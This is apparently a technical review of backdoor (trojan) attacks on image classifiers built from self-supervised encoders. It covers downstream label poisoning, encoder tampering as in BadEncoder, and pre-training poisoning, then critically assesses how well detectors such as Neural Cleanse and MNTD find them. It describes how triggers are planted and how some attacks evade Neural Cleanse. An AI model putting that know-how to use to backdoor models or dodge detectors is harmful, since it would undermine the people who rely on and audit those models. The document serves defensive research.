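# Model-level backdoor detection for classifiers built on self-supervised models

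## Where a backdoor can enter a classifier built on a self-supervised model

A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output chosen by an attacker when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a small coloured square in one corner of an image or a rare word in a text. The label the attacker wants such inputs to receive is the target class. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor because the model works normally without the trigger. Model-level backdoor detection means trying to determine from the finished network whether it contains a backdoor.

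Many classifiers are now built in two stages, often by different parties. One organisation trains a large encoder on unlabelled data and publishes it. Someone else downloads it, adds a small classification head and trains the head on labelled examples of their own task. An attacker can insert a backdoor at several points in this process, and the point of entry determines which part of the finished classifier contains it.

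### The encoder and the head

A self-supervised encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector of features. Its training signal comes from the data itself rather than from human labels. For images, the training method is usually contrastive learning, masked-image modelling, or a mixture of the two.

Contrastive learning rests on the idea that two altered copies of one picture should get similar features. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, gave a version that became a standard reference. From a batch of $N$ images they make $2N$ "views" by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns each view into features, and a small extra network turns those features into a vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, training minimises

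$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $\tau$ is a scaling constant and the sum runs over all the other views in the batch. The loss falls when the two views of one image move together and away from everything else. After training, the developers throw the extra network away and keep the encoder.

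Masked-image modelling trains a model to fill in hidden parts of an image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches and hide 75% of them at random. The encoder processes only the visible patches, and a second network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels. The loss is the mean squared error on the hidden patches. Here too, the developers discard the decoder after training.

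Current encoders are very large. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta with 6.7 billion parameters, trained with one objective on whole images and another on masked patches. An automatic procedure picked the largest curated part of its training data, 1,689 million images, from about 17 billion public Instagram pictures.

The classifier computes $h(f(x))$, where $f$ is the encoder and $h$ is the head. The simplest head is one linear layer. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025) gives the usual notation, $z = f(x)$ and $y = Wz$, where the matrix $W$ has one row for each class and one column for each feature. A linear head for ten classes on DINOv3's 4,096 features therefore has 40,960 weights, while the encoder has billions. Some heads are bigger. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph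 classification* (2025), the head on a frozen DINOv3 encoder had about 2.1 million parameters, which is still far fewer than the encoder has.

Linear probing trains only $h$ and freezes the encoder $f$. Full fine-tuning trains both, which *Fine tuning Pre trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels* (2023) notes adapts better but takes far more computation. Which method is more accurate depends partly on the test data. In the experiments of *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy against 82.9% for linear probing when the test data resembled the training data, but 59.3% against 66.2% when they did not. The encoder also matters. For one masked autoencoder, He and colleagues reported 84.9% with fine-tuning and only 73.5% with a linear probe. Researchers long used linear probing mainly to measure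 how good an encoder's features were, but Siméoni and colleagues now present a single frozen encoder as a practical basis for many tasks at once, so classifiers with a frozen $f$ and a small $h$ are also useful outside research.

### Three phases of attack

*Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) sorts the attacks by the phase in which they happen. The last column of the table shows the resulting classifier under linear probing, with a tilde on the part the attack altered.

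| Phase | What the attacker alters | What the attacker knows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream | A share of the labelled examples for the head | The downstream task, but neither the encoder nor its training data | $\tilde h(f(x))$ |
| Release | The weights of a trained encoder | The whole encoder, but not its training data, the downstream data or the downstream training schedule | $h(\tilde f(x))$ |
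| Pre-training | A small share of the unlabelled images | Nothing about the model's settings | $h(\tilde f(x))$ |

In a downstream-phase attack the encoder is clean, and the poisoned examples show the trigger together with the target label. Under linear probing their effect stays inside $W$. Let $w_t$ and $w_y$ be the rows of $W$ for the target class and for an input's true class. On an input $\tilde x$ that contains the trigger, the classifier prefers the target class to the true one when

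$$(w_t - w_y) \cdot f(\tilde x) > 0.$$

Poisoned labels can change the rows, but not the feature vector, which comes from the clean encoder. The attack can therefore work only if a clean encoder's features already register the trigger. Good encoders register even very small triggers. Shen and colleagues poisoned 50 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using a square that covered 0.05% of the picture. The resulting classifier assigned 89.37% of test images with the trigger to the target class.

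A release-phase attacker tampers with the encoder before others download it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describe the obvious route, in which the attacker takes a model from a public hosting site, plants the backdoor, and uploads the result under a similar name. *BadEncoder* (2021) introduced an attack of this kind, in which classifiers for several different tasks inherit the backdoor from one encoder. In the version that Shen and colleagues tested, the altered encoder gives images with the trigger nearly the same features as a reference picture of the target class. The victim then trains the head $h$ on clean labels, and $h$ assigns these images to the target class because of their features, even though nobody has tampered with $W$. The attack is less reliable because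 the attacker does not know the downstream task, and its success rate in these tests ranged from 66% to 99%.

Pre-training gives an attacker the least to work with, because unlabelled images have no labels to falsify. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues put a trigger only on images of the target category before contrastive training. Random cropping often leaves the trigger in one view of an image but not the other. The loss pulls the two views together, so the encoder learns to associate the trigger with the category. The researchers then trained linear classifiers on the features without further poisoning. With MoCo v2, a contrastive method, these classifiers wrongly assigned an average of 14 triggered test images to the target class when the encoder was clean and 2,383 when it was poisoned. The attack had little effect on two older training methods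 that do not compare views, which is good evidence for the cropping explanation. Saha and colleagues also point out that inspecting unlabelled images by hand costs about as much as labelling them, so nobody inspects a billion images this way.

Recent work on defending encoders classifies attacks more coarsely. *DEFUSE* (2026) and *The Platonic Defense* (2026) both distinguish poisoning the pre-training data from interfering directly with the encoder. *DEFUSE* also assumes that the interfering attacker controls the pre-training data, the architecture and the whole training process, which is more than Shen and colleagues assumed. These differences matter less than they seem to for someone who receives only the finished classifier, because each of these attacks leaves an altered $f$ under an honestly trained $h$.

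The division between head and encoder holds only while the encoder stays frozen. Under full fine-tuning, poisoned labels change $f$ and $h$ together, and even benign fine-tuning changes the weights of a backdoored encoder after the attacker no longer controls it. Attackers can plan for this. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a "latent" backdoor that has no visible effect until the user fine-tunes the model.

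Two measurements show whether an attack worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Shen and colleagues use that term only for a clean classifier and call the same measure "test accuracy" for a backdoored one. A stealthy attack keeps the two close. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the backdoored classifier assigns to the target class. In one of their downstream-phase attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 87.73% to 86.64%, and the attack success rate was 99.62%.

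An attack's success rate should be compared with a baseline, the share of the same triggered inputs that a clean classifier puts into the target class. In the example just given, the baseline was 10%, about what one expects with ten equally common classes. But when Shen and colleagues tried the single-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues on a masked autoencoder, they measured a success rate of 53.04% against a baseline of 50.21%. The attack added less than three percentage points, so failing to detect a backdoor like this one is not a serious failure for a detector.

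### What a detector can examine

Xu and colleagues distinguish detection at the level of the dataset, the input and the model. Dataset-level detection looks for poisoned examples in the training data. It cannot detect a release-phase attack, which leaves the training data unchanged, and the builder of a downstream classifier seldom has the encoder's pre-training data anyway. Input-level detection judges each input as it reaches the running model. *DEFUSE*, a current example, reconstructs an image from the encoder's features and checks whether it matches the original in meaning. This adds computation to every query. Model-level detection judges the network once, before deployment. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on this level because organisations often acquire models from outside and cannot see how the supplier trained them.

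A model-level detector can use gradients through the network, the network's outputs on chosen inputs, or the network's parameters treated as data.

For each class, trigger inversion uses the model's gradients to search for a small change that would push every input in a clean set into that class. A real trigger is a shortcut to the target class, so the change found for that class should be unusually small. Neural Cleanse, the best-known method, compares the classes using an anomaly index and flags the model when the index exceeds 2. In tests by Shen and colleagues, it flagged only the downstream-phase attacks. The method needs the model's weights and some clean inputs, usually from a labelled test set, but no shadow models (models that the defender trains, some clean and some backdoored, to teach a detector the difference). It also needs at least three classes, because neither of two classes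 can be identified as an outlier. Although the repeated search is slow, Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially as the models grew.

Meta-classifiers work from a suspect model's outputs, without its weights. In MNTD, the method of Xu and colleagues, the defender trains 2,048 clean shadow models and 2,048 backdoored ones with randomly drawn triggers. The defender then trains another network, the meta-classifier, to distinguish the two groups by their outputs on ten queries, and adjusts the queries during the same training. On a ten-class task, the meta-classifier therefore classifies a suspect model from 100 numbers. The defender must also have labelled clean data for the same task, which in the experiments came to 2% of the original training set. Although the backdoored shadow models all came from poisoned training data,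 Xu and colleagues report that the meta-classifier also did well on kinds of attack absent from its training, including direct changes to a model's parameters. Training the shadow models takes little computation if the defender plants the backdoors in thousands of heads on one frozen encoder, but a great deal if the defender must train thousands of backdoored encoders.

Weight analysis never runs the model. The detector computes statistics of the parameters, such as means, norms and singular values, and passes them to an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest. It needs no clean inputs, but it does need a collection of models labelled clean or backdoored, which in practice means shadow models or a published reference set. According to Reese and colleagues, the approach is fast and works best on small models, and its signal is weaker in large ones. They also found the task much easier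 when all the models descended from one source model, because the defender can subtract the source's weights and study the difference. Linear probing is the extreme case, because if the encoder is a trusted published copy, the classifiers differ only in $h$. If the encoder is under suspicion, the defender may have no clean copy to subtract.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Most of these methods give each model a score, and the defender flags a model whose score passes a threshold. Suppose four backdoored models score 3.1, 2.4, 2.2 and 1.3, and five clean models score 2.6, 1.8, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7. With the threshold at 2, the detector flags three of the four backdoored models, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five clean ones, a false positive rate of 20%. With the threshold at 1, it flags all four backdoored models but also three of the five clean ones. The true positive rate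 has risen to 100%, but the detector has not improved, since flagging every model would also give a rate of 100%.

The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a random backdoored model scores above a random clean one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the backdoored model scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUC is 0.80. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. TrojAI's main measure was originally cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Its organisers changed to AUC after they saw teams spending much of their effort on adjusting stated probabilities, when the aim was to test whether a detector could tell backdoored models from clean ones.

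A user cannot choose a threshold from the AUC alone, and the choice is difficult because most models that people receive are benign, as Xu and colleagues remark. If 20 of 1,000 downloaded models carry a backdoor, the detector from the example, with its threshold at 2, finds 15 of them but also flags 196 of the 980 clean models, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct. Calculating this figure requires scores from clean classifiers as well as backdoored ones. The clean classifiers must be built on the same kind of encoder and trained in the same way, and there must be enough of them to estimate how often the detector flags a clean model.

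## Neural Cleanse on classifiers built from masked-image models

Two of the six Neural Cleanse scans that Shen and colleagues ran in 2022 detected a downstream-phase attack on a frozen masked-image encoder. These detections are the most direct evidence that a model-level detector can find such an attack, but the strength of that evidence depends on how Neural Cleanse calculates its score and how close the two scores were to the threshold.

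### From a recovered trigger to an anomaly index

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) starts from a bound. If a trigger sends every input to the target class, the smallest change with the same effect cannot be larger than that trigger. Attackers keep their triggers small to stay unnoticed, so the target class should require a smaller change than the other classes.

The detector searches for the smallest change one class at a time. It describes a candidate trigger by a pattern $\Delta$, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel position. The candidate alters an image $x$ as follows, where $i,j$ is the position and $c$ the colour channel:

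$$A(x,m,\Delta)_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image. Where it is 0, the image stays as it was, and values in between blend the two. The early attacks used only 0 and 1, but a continuous mask lets the detector follow gradients. For a candidate class $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean images, the detector then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t,\, h(f(A(x,m,\Delta)))\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}$$

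The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the classifier assigns the altered images to $y_t$. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, which for an opaque patch is the number of pixels it covers. The coefficient $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the recovered trigger works on more than 99% of the clean images. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout.

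After searching every class, the detector has one norm per class, $n_1, \dots, n_K$. It takes their median $M$ and then the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median of the distances $|n_i - M|$. The anomaly index of a class whose norm lies below the median is

$$a_i = \frac{M - n_i}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

For normally distributed norms, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation, so the index is roughly the number of standard deviations by which a class's norm falls below the median. The detector flags the model if any class has an index above 2 and reports that class as the target. It ignores unusually large norms because a class that is hard to reach doesn't suggest a backdoor.

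Suppose a ten-class model gives the norms 33, 40, 44, 46, 48, 50, 52, 54, 56 and 60. The median is 49. The distances from it are 16, 9, 5, 3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 11, and their median, the MAD, is 5. The class with the norm of 33 therefore has an index of 16 / (1.4826 × 5) = 2.16, and Neural Cleanse flags the model. If that norm were three pixels larger, at 36, the median and the MAD would not change, but the index would be 13 / (1.4826 × 5) = 1.75 and the model would pass.

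The formula also caps the index at $M / (1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD})$, because no norm can be less than zero. If the MAD is more than about a third of the median, this cap is below 2, and the detector cannot flag the model however small the real trigger is. Neural Cleanse thus relies on the clean classes being about equally hard to reach, which depends on the task and the encoder as much as on the attack.

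Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored convolutional networks. Four recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. They had learned the backdoor from training sets in which 10% to 20% of the images had a white square in the corner, covering about 1% of the picture. The other two were face-recognition models from the developers of an earlier attack, with triggers that covered 7% of the picture. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models all stayed below 2. The recovered masks were usually smaller than the real triggers. On traffic signs, the mask's norm was 14.71 for a trigger of 16 pixels, and on one of the face models from the earlier attack it was 311 for a trigger of 3,481 pixels. The search was slow when there were many classes. It took 5.2 hours for a model with 1,283 classes, although stopping early on unpromising classes cut this to 1.3 hours.

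One of the six models recognised 65 faces and was built by retraining the last four layers of a 16-layer network that other people had trained. It is only a partial precedent for classifiers built on somebody else's self-supervised encoder, because that network was trained on labelled faces and four layers can learn much more from poisoned examples than a linear head can.

### Six scans of masked-image classifiers

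Shen and colleagues used two encoders, CAE and the masked autoencoder (MAE) of He and colleagues. Both are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, here of 16 × 16 pixels in an image of 224 × 224. MAE predicts the pixels of missing patches, while CAE predicts codes that a separate network assigns to those patches.

For the downstream-phase and release-phase attacks, the researchers used the public versions of these encoders, trained on ImageNet. For the pre-training-phase attacks, they had to train poisoned encoders themselves, using only 20 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to save computation. In every case, they then froze the encoder and trained a linear head for 30 epochs. The tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and STL10 (ten classes, with only 500 training images each).

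The table gives the attack success rates in per cent, with the baseline for a clean classifier in brackets.

| Encoder | Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Downstream | 99.62 (10.00) | 98.74 (1.00) | 97.40 (10.00) |
| MAE | Release | 96.48 (10.00) | 67.57 (1.00) | 99.18 (10.00) |
| MAE | Pre-training, one trigger | 53.04 (50.21) | 19.75 (4.34) | 28.88 (15.10) |
| MAE | Pre-training, nine triggers | 98.89 (57.04) | 19.44 (1.84) | 97.74 (17.51) |
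| CAE | Downstream | 99.58 (11.68) | 98.64 (0.69) | 97.99 (9.95) |
| CAE | Release | 90.01 (11.68) | 66.34 (0.69) | 95.88 (9.95) |
| CAE | Pre-training, one trigger | 26.58 (28.29) | 8.61 (6.05) | 12.46 (11.68) |
| CAE | Pre-training, nine triggers | 51.95 (34.54) | 14.14 (8.97) | 15.66 (12.53) |

The downstream-phase attack almost always succeeded on both encoders and all three tasks. It also reduced accuracy on clean images the most, from 68.30% to 63.69% on CIFAR-100 with MAE. Pre-training attacks with one trigger mostly failed. Shen and colleagues suggest that masking often hides a single trigger during training, so they tried nine copies spread across the image. This raised the success rate to about 98% on two of the tasks with MAE, but helped much less with CAE.

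They then ran Neural Cleanse with its default settings on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and STL10, using the clean test images for the search. These are the anomaly indices:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream | 2.27 | 2.15 | Flagged, with the correct target class |
| Release | 0.82 | 1.48 | Missed |
| Pre-training, nine triggers | 1.57 | 1.97 | Missed |

Shen and colleagues do not name the encoder behind these six classifiers. It was probably MAE, since the success rates they report when testing another defence match those of the MAE models.

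Trigger size may partly explain the two pre-training results. The trigger's nine squares of 50 × 50 pixels cover about 45% of the image. In the original tests by Wang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse stopped detecting triggers that covered more than 18% of a digit image or about 19% of a traffic-sign image. Size does not explain the misses on the release-phase models, whose trigger was a single square of 50 × 50 pixels, or 5% of the image.

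Shen and colleagues also tried STRIP, which tests each input by blending it with other images. On CIFAR-10, it missed 0.75% of the triggered images in the downstream-phase attack and 99.50% in the release-phase attack. Spectral signatures, which searches the training data for outliers, detected the downstream-phase poison when it made up half of the examples but not when it made up 1%.

### How much two detections show

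The claim that Neural Cleanse detects downstream-phase attacks on these classifiers is based on two models, both of which scored just above the threshold of 2. With the median and the MAD held fixed, the CIFAR-10 model would have passed as clean if the gap between its smallest norm and the median had been 12% narrower, and the STL10 model if the gap had been 7% narrower. Neural Cleanse's search starts from a random point and can end in different places, so a second run might have put either model below 2. Wang and colleagues averaged some of their indices over ten runs per model, but Shen and colleagues report a single index per model with no measure of spread.

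Even if both scores are stable, two detections in two attempts are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A detector that catches only 16% of such models would catch two out of two about 2.5% of the time (0.16 × 0.16 ≈ 0.025), so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 16% to 100%. Raising the lower end to 80% would take 17 detections in a row.

Neural Cleanse flagged the right class both times, which is better evidence that the two detections were not luck. If the norms of clean classes were normally distributed, one particular class would fall below the threshold by chance about 2.3% of the time, and this would happen in two independent models only about once in 2,000 attempts. However, the target class might be naturally easy to reach on these encoders, with or without a backdoor, in which case Neural Cleanse would flag it on a clean classifier too. Scanning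 a clean classifier for each task would have settled this, but Shen and colleagues report no such scan.

The poisoning rate is another problem. In their description of the downstream-phase attack, the attacker can inject only "a small number of labeled poisoned samples". But the success rates in the main results, 99.62% and 97.40%, also appear in the spectral signatures test, where they belong to models trained with half of the examples poisoned. An appendix figure on trigger size also gives a poisoning rate of 50%. Neural Cleanse probably scanned the models from the main results, in which case half of their training examples were poisoned, compared with 10% to 20% for the networks in the original tests.

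Counting the labels would expose a training set like that. In CIFAR-10 each class normally has 10% of the labels, but if an attacker relabels a random half of the images as the target class, that class ends up with about 55%. The much lighter attack on CIFAR-10, which uses only 50 poisoned images and a 5 × 5 pixel trigger, is more worrying. Shen and colleagues did not report a Neural Cleanse scan of that classifier.

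The result of such a scan is hard to predict. A 5 × 5 pixel trigger has a mask norm of 25, compared with 2,500 for a 50 × 50 trigger, and the bound behind Neural Cleanse implies that a smaller trigger should leave a smaller recovered mask. But the bound assumes that the trigger always works. Neural Cleanse searches for a change that moves more than 99% of clean images to the target class, and the attacker's own trigger moved only 89%, so the search would have to add to that trigger to reach the threshold. With lighter poisoning, training also does less to align the head's weights for the target class with the trigger's features. Neural Cleanse has missed weakly trained backdoors of this kind elsewhere.

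### How often a clean classifier would set off the alarm

Without scans of clean classifiers, the false positive rate at a threshold of 2 is unknown. A rough calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that the norms of a clean model's classes are independent draws from a normal distribution, and that the median and the MAD estimate its centre and spread exactly. Each class then has a 2.28% chance of an index above 2. The model has $K$ classes, and one of them is enough to flag it, so the chance of a false alarm is

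$$1 - (1 - 0.0228)^K$$

This gives 21% for a model with ten classes, 63% for one with 43, and 90% for one with 100. With only ten norms, the median and MAD are rough estimates, which would probably raise the 21% figure.

Wang and colleagues interpret the index more favourably, stating that a point with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier and that a model with an index above 3 has more than a 99.7% probability of being infected. These percentages are the shares of a normal distribution within two and three standard deviations of its centre. They measure how often an ordinary class stays within those limits, not the probability that a class outside them is abnormal. They also apply to one class at a time, while the detector always takes the most extreme of $K$ classes.

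The clean models in the original tests nevertheless produced far fewer false alarms than the calculation predicts. They had 10, 43, 65, 1,283 and 2,622 classes, and all had an index below 2. If the norms were normally distributed, the chance that the three models with the fewest classes would all stay below 2 would be about 7%, and for the model with 1,283 classes it would be practically zero. So the norms of those networks were not normally distributed. Wang and colleagues note that the distribution is asymmetric and cannot go below zero. A short lower tail would explain the lack of false alarms.

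Wang and colleagues' backdoored models fit that explanation less well. In the face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, Neural Cleanse flagged the target class but also 23 classes that had no backdoor, compared with about 29 predicted by the normal assumption. They regard the extra flags as harmless because those classes are easier to reach than the others and repairing them lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. That is reasonable for someone who already intends to repair the model, but the extra flags show that a class can have an index above 2 without any backdoor, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust the model.

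*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports cases from tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which Neural Cleanse found a highly successful trigger for classes with no backdoor. One trigger recovered on CIFAR-10 looked like an aeroplane, and the model predicted "airplane". Such a pattern exploits the network's ordinary sensitivities. Neural Cleanse's search can also get stuck in a poor solution and miss a real patch trigger.

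The sample of clean models is also small, and zero false alarms in five models is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 52%. All five were convolutional networks trained with labels. How much the norms vary between classes depends on the classifier, so a threshold that suits those networks may not suit a linear head on a frozen vision transformer.

### Later tests on frozen encoders

Two later experiments ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers that combined a frozen pre-trained network with a small trained part, and both included clean models. Neither used a linear head as the trained part, so they are similar to the 2022 tests but do not replicate them.

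Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, left the pre-trained network unchanged and trained a "visual prompt", a 30-pixel-wide border that the user places around every input image. They poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images with a small black-and-white patch in one corner, and the resulting prompts had attack success rates above 99%. The attack is similar to the one in the 2022 tests but uses a tenth as much poisoning.

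Huang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with its default settings, which flag a prompt when its anomaly index exceeds 2, on five clean and five backdoored prompts, using four pre-trained networks. On three networks trained only on images, this threshold missed most or many of the backdoored prompts. On CLIP, a pair of encoders trained to match images with their captions, it raised many false alarms. The index also didn't reliably show whether the search had recovered the real trigger. One recovered trigger was in the correct corner although the index was only 1.82, while another was in the wrong place with an index of 3.73. Such mismatches occurred about half the time.

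The low detection rates may partly reflect weak classifiers. With the three image-only networks, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 55% to 64%, compared with 93% for CLIP. Wang and colleagues point out that the norms of clean classes measure how distinct the classes are. If a classifier confuses its classes, small changes will push images into any of them, and a real trigger stands out less. But low accuracy cannot explain the false alarms on CLIP.

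MNTD, the meta-classifier method of Xu and colleagues, did detect the backdoors, reaching an AUC of 1.0 when Huang and colleagues applied it to prompts for CLIP. It still reached 0.995 when the backdoored training prompts all had the trigger in one corner and the test prompts had it elsewhere. The detector needed about 60 prompts for training, and Huang and colleagues object that a customer who could train 60 prompts would have no reason to buy one. This objection is weaker for an auditor who checks many classifiers built on the same public encoder.

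Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) ran the larger test in *CLIP-Inspector*. They froze both of CLIP's encoders and trained a two-layer network that adjusts the class text prompts for each image. For each of ten datasets, they made one clean model and four backdoored ones, poisoning 10% of the training images for the backdoored models. At a threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse identified the correct target class in 4 of the 40 backdoored models. Its AUC for separating backdoored models from clean ones was 0.495, which is no better than guessing.

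Across all 50 models, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 140 of the 2,180 non-target classes, or 6.4%. Jindal and colleagues break these counts down by dataset and by attack, and the difference between the two totals gives the figure for the ten clean models, 19 of 444 classes, or 4.3%. The simple calculation, which assumes normality, predicts 2.3%. It therefore understates how often Neural Cleanse flags harmless classes on these frozen encoders, although it overstated the rate for the clean networks of 2019.

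This does not contradict the two detections in the masked-image experiment, because none of the four attacks used a small opaque patch. One overlaid a faint pattern on the whole image, one bent the image slightly, one changed scattered pixels, and one added an image-wide disturbance of at most 4 steps on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255. Neural Cleanse is badly suited to triggers like this image-wide disturbance. To shift every pixel of a mid-grey image by 4 steps, its mask needs a value of at least 0.03 everywhere, giving a norm of about 1,570 over 224 × 224 pixels. An opaque square of 40 × 40 pixels has about the same norm, although a person would not see the 4-step change. Jindal and colleagues also tested Neural Cleanse as a rival to their own detector, and ran it on 1,000 unlabelled photographs of unrelated subjects, whereas Shen and colleagues had used the clean test images of the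 task itself.

That detector, CLIP-Inspector, also works by trigger inversion, but it defines a small trigger as one that changes each pixel by at most 4 steps. It then looks for a class that stands out both in how many images the recovered trigger sends to it and in how easily the search found that trigger. Its AUC was 0.973. It flagged 38 of the 40 backdoored models and one of the ten clean ones, and it took less than an hour for 50 classes, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse. The 4-step limit exactly matched the strength of one of the attacks, which must have helped, but the detector also did well on the other three. So trigger inversion can work on a frozen encoder, and Neural Cleanse probably failed in this test largely because it measures triggers by the area of an opaque mask.

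An attacker who knows about Neural Cleanse can exploit the same weakness. *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack that adjusts the trigger's opacity. On six image datasets, the target classes' anomaly indices ranged from 0.09 to 1.76, so Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor on all six.

### Vision transformers and full fine-tuning

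On a vision transformer, the search for a trigger can fail, which makes the index meaningless. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports a test on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet pictures. The attack wrote the backdoor directly into the weights, so it was not a downstream-phase attack, and its trigger covered about 1.5% of the image. Even with the search limited to triggers of about that area, Neural Cleanse flagged the wrong class, "pencil sharpener", with an index of 3.05. The trigger it recovered for that class sent only 0.03% of images there, and the trigger it recovered for the real target class sent no images to that class.

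The search had found no working trigger for either class, so comparing the sizes of the two masks was pointless, even though an index above 3 would have counted as a confident detection in 2019. A user can avoid this mistake by testing each recovered trigger on fresh images before looking at the index. Shen and colleagues report neither the recovered triggers nor their success rates. They report that the flagged class was correct in both of their detections, which makes a failed search less likely in those two cases. A failed search may explain why Neural Cleanse missed the other four models.

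All the scanned masked-image classifiers were trained by linear probing. Full fine-tuning on the poisoned labels would also change the encoder, which could raise or lower Neural Cleanse's anomaly index. The encoder could learn to respond more strongly to the trigger, which would let a smaller mask reach the target class and raise the index. But fine-tuning would also change the distances between the other classes, which affect the index too. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on poisoned digits, traffic signs and video faces had learned the backdoor in all their layers, so their high indices are better evidence about fully trained models than about a poisoned head on a clean encoder.

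Jindal and colleagues come closest to testing both frozen and fully fine-tuned encoders. They fully fine-tuned CLIP on images poisoned with a patch of random noise, a triangle or a piece of text, and CLIP-Inspector distinguished the clean models from the poisoned ones in every case. However, they did not run Neural Cleanse on these models, and they changed the triggers along with the training method. A direct comparison would require training classifiers both ways with the same encoder, task and poisoned training set, then scanning several clean and backdoored copies of each.

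## Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD when the backdoor is in the encoder

When someone trains a clean head on a frozen, backdoored encoder, the whole backdoor is in the encoder. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in both release-phase classifiers that Shen and colleagues scanned. Other researchers have tried Neural Cleanse, ABS and the meta-classifier method MNTD on similar classifiers. Most of these scans also missed the backdoor, but two nearly identical experiments gave opposite results.

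### How BadEncoder alters an encoder

In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong start with a clean encoder $f$ and retrain it into an altered encoder $\tilde f$. The attacker chooses a trigger $e$ and a reference image $r$ of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck from the internet. The retraining has three aims:

$$\tilde f(x \oplus e) \approx \tilde f(r), \qquad \tilde f(r) \approx f(r), \qquad \tilde f(x) \approx f(x)$$

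Here $x$ is an ordinary image and $x \oplus e$ is the same image with the trigger added. The first condition gives every image with the trigger almost the same features as the reference image. The second keeps the reference image's features close to those from the clean encoder, so a head trained later will probably still classify that image as a truck. The third preserves accuracy on ordinary images.

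The attacker does not control the head, so the attack works only if the victim's head assigns the reference image to the target class. Jia and colleagues tried three photographs of trucks. The attack success rate was 99.73% with one of them but 11.64% and 0.23% with the other two, because the victim's classifier did not recognise them as trucks.

For their main tests, Jia and colleagues trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, by contrastive learning on CIFAR-10 images without their labels. The trigger was a white 10 × 10 pixel square in the corner of a 32 × 32 image, covering about 10% of it. The heads were larger than a linear probe, with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units. They trained these heads on clean labels for three tasks: GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign), SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers) and STL10.

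They then ran Neural Cleanse on each classifier, using the detector's public code, its recommended settings and the task's clean test images. Each figure in brackets is the share of triggered images that a classifier built on the clean encoder assigns to the target class.

| Task | Target class | Attack success rate (%) | Accuracy with clean encoder (%) | Accuracy with altered encoder (%) | Anomaly index |
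|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Priority sign | 98.64 (2.79) | 81.84 | 82.27 | 1.940 |
| SVHN | Digit one | 99.14 (37.53) | 58.50 | 69.32 | 1.340 |
| STL10 | Truck | 99.73 (10.38) | 76.14 | 76.18 | 1.251 |

All three indices are below 2, so Neural Cleanse missed all three backdoors. Trigger size probably wasn't the reason, because in the original tests Neural Cleanse failed only on triggers covering more than about 18% of the image.

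The GTSRB index is only 3% below the threshold, which is weak evidence that the detector nearly found the backdoor, because with 43 classes the most extreme class can easily score close to 2 by chance. The other two indices are typical of a clean model. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), for example, the highest index for a clean ten-class CIFAR-10 model was 1.32. However, that model was not built on a self-supervised encoder, and Jia and colleagues give no indices for clean classifiers on their three tasks.

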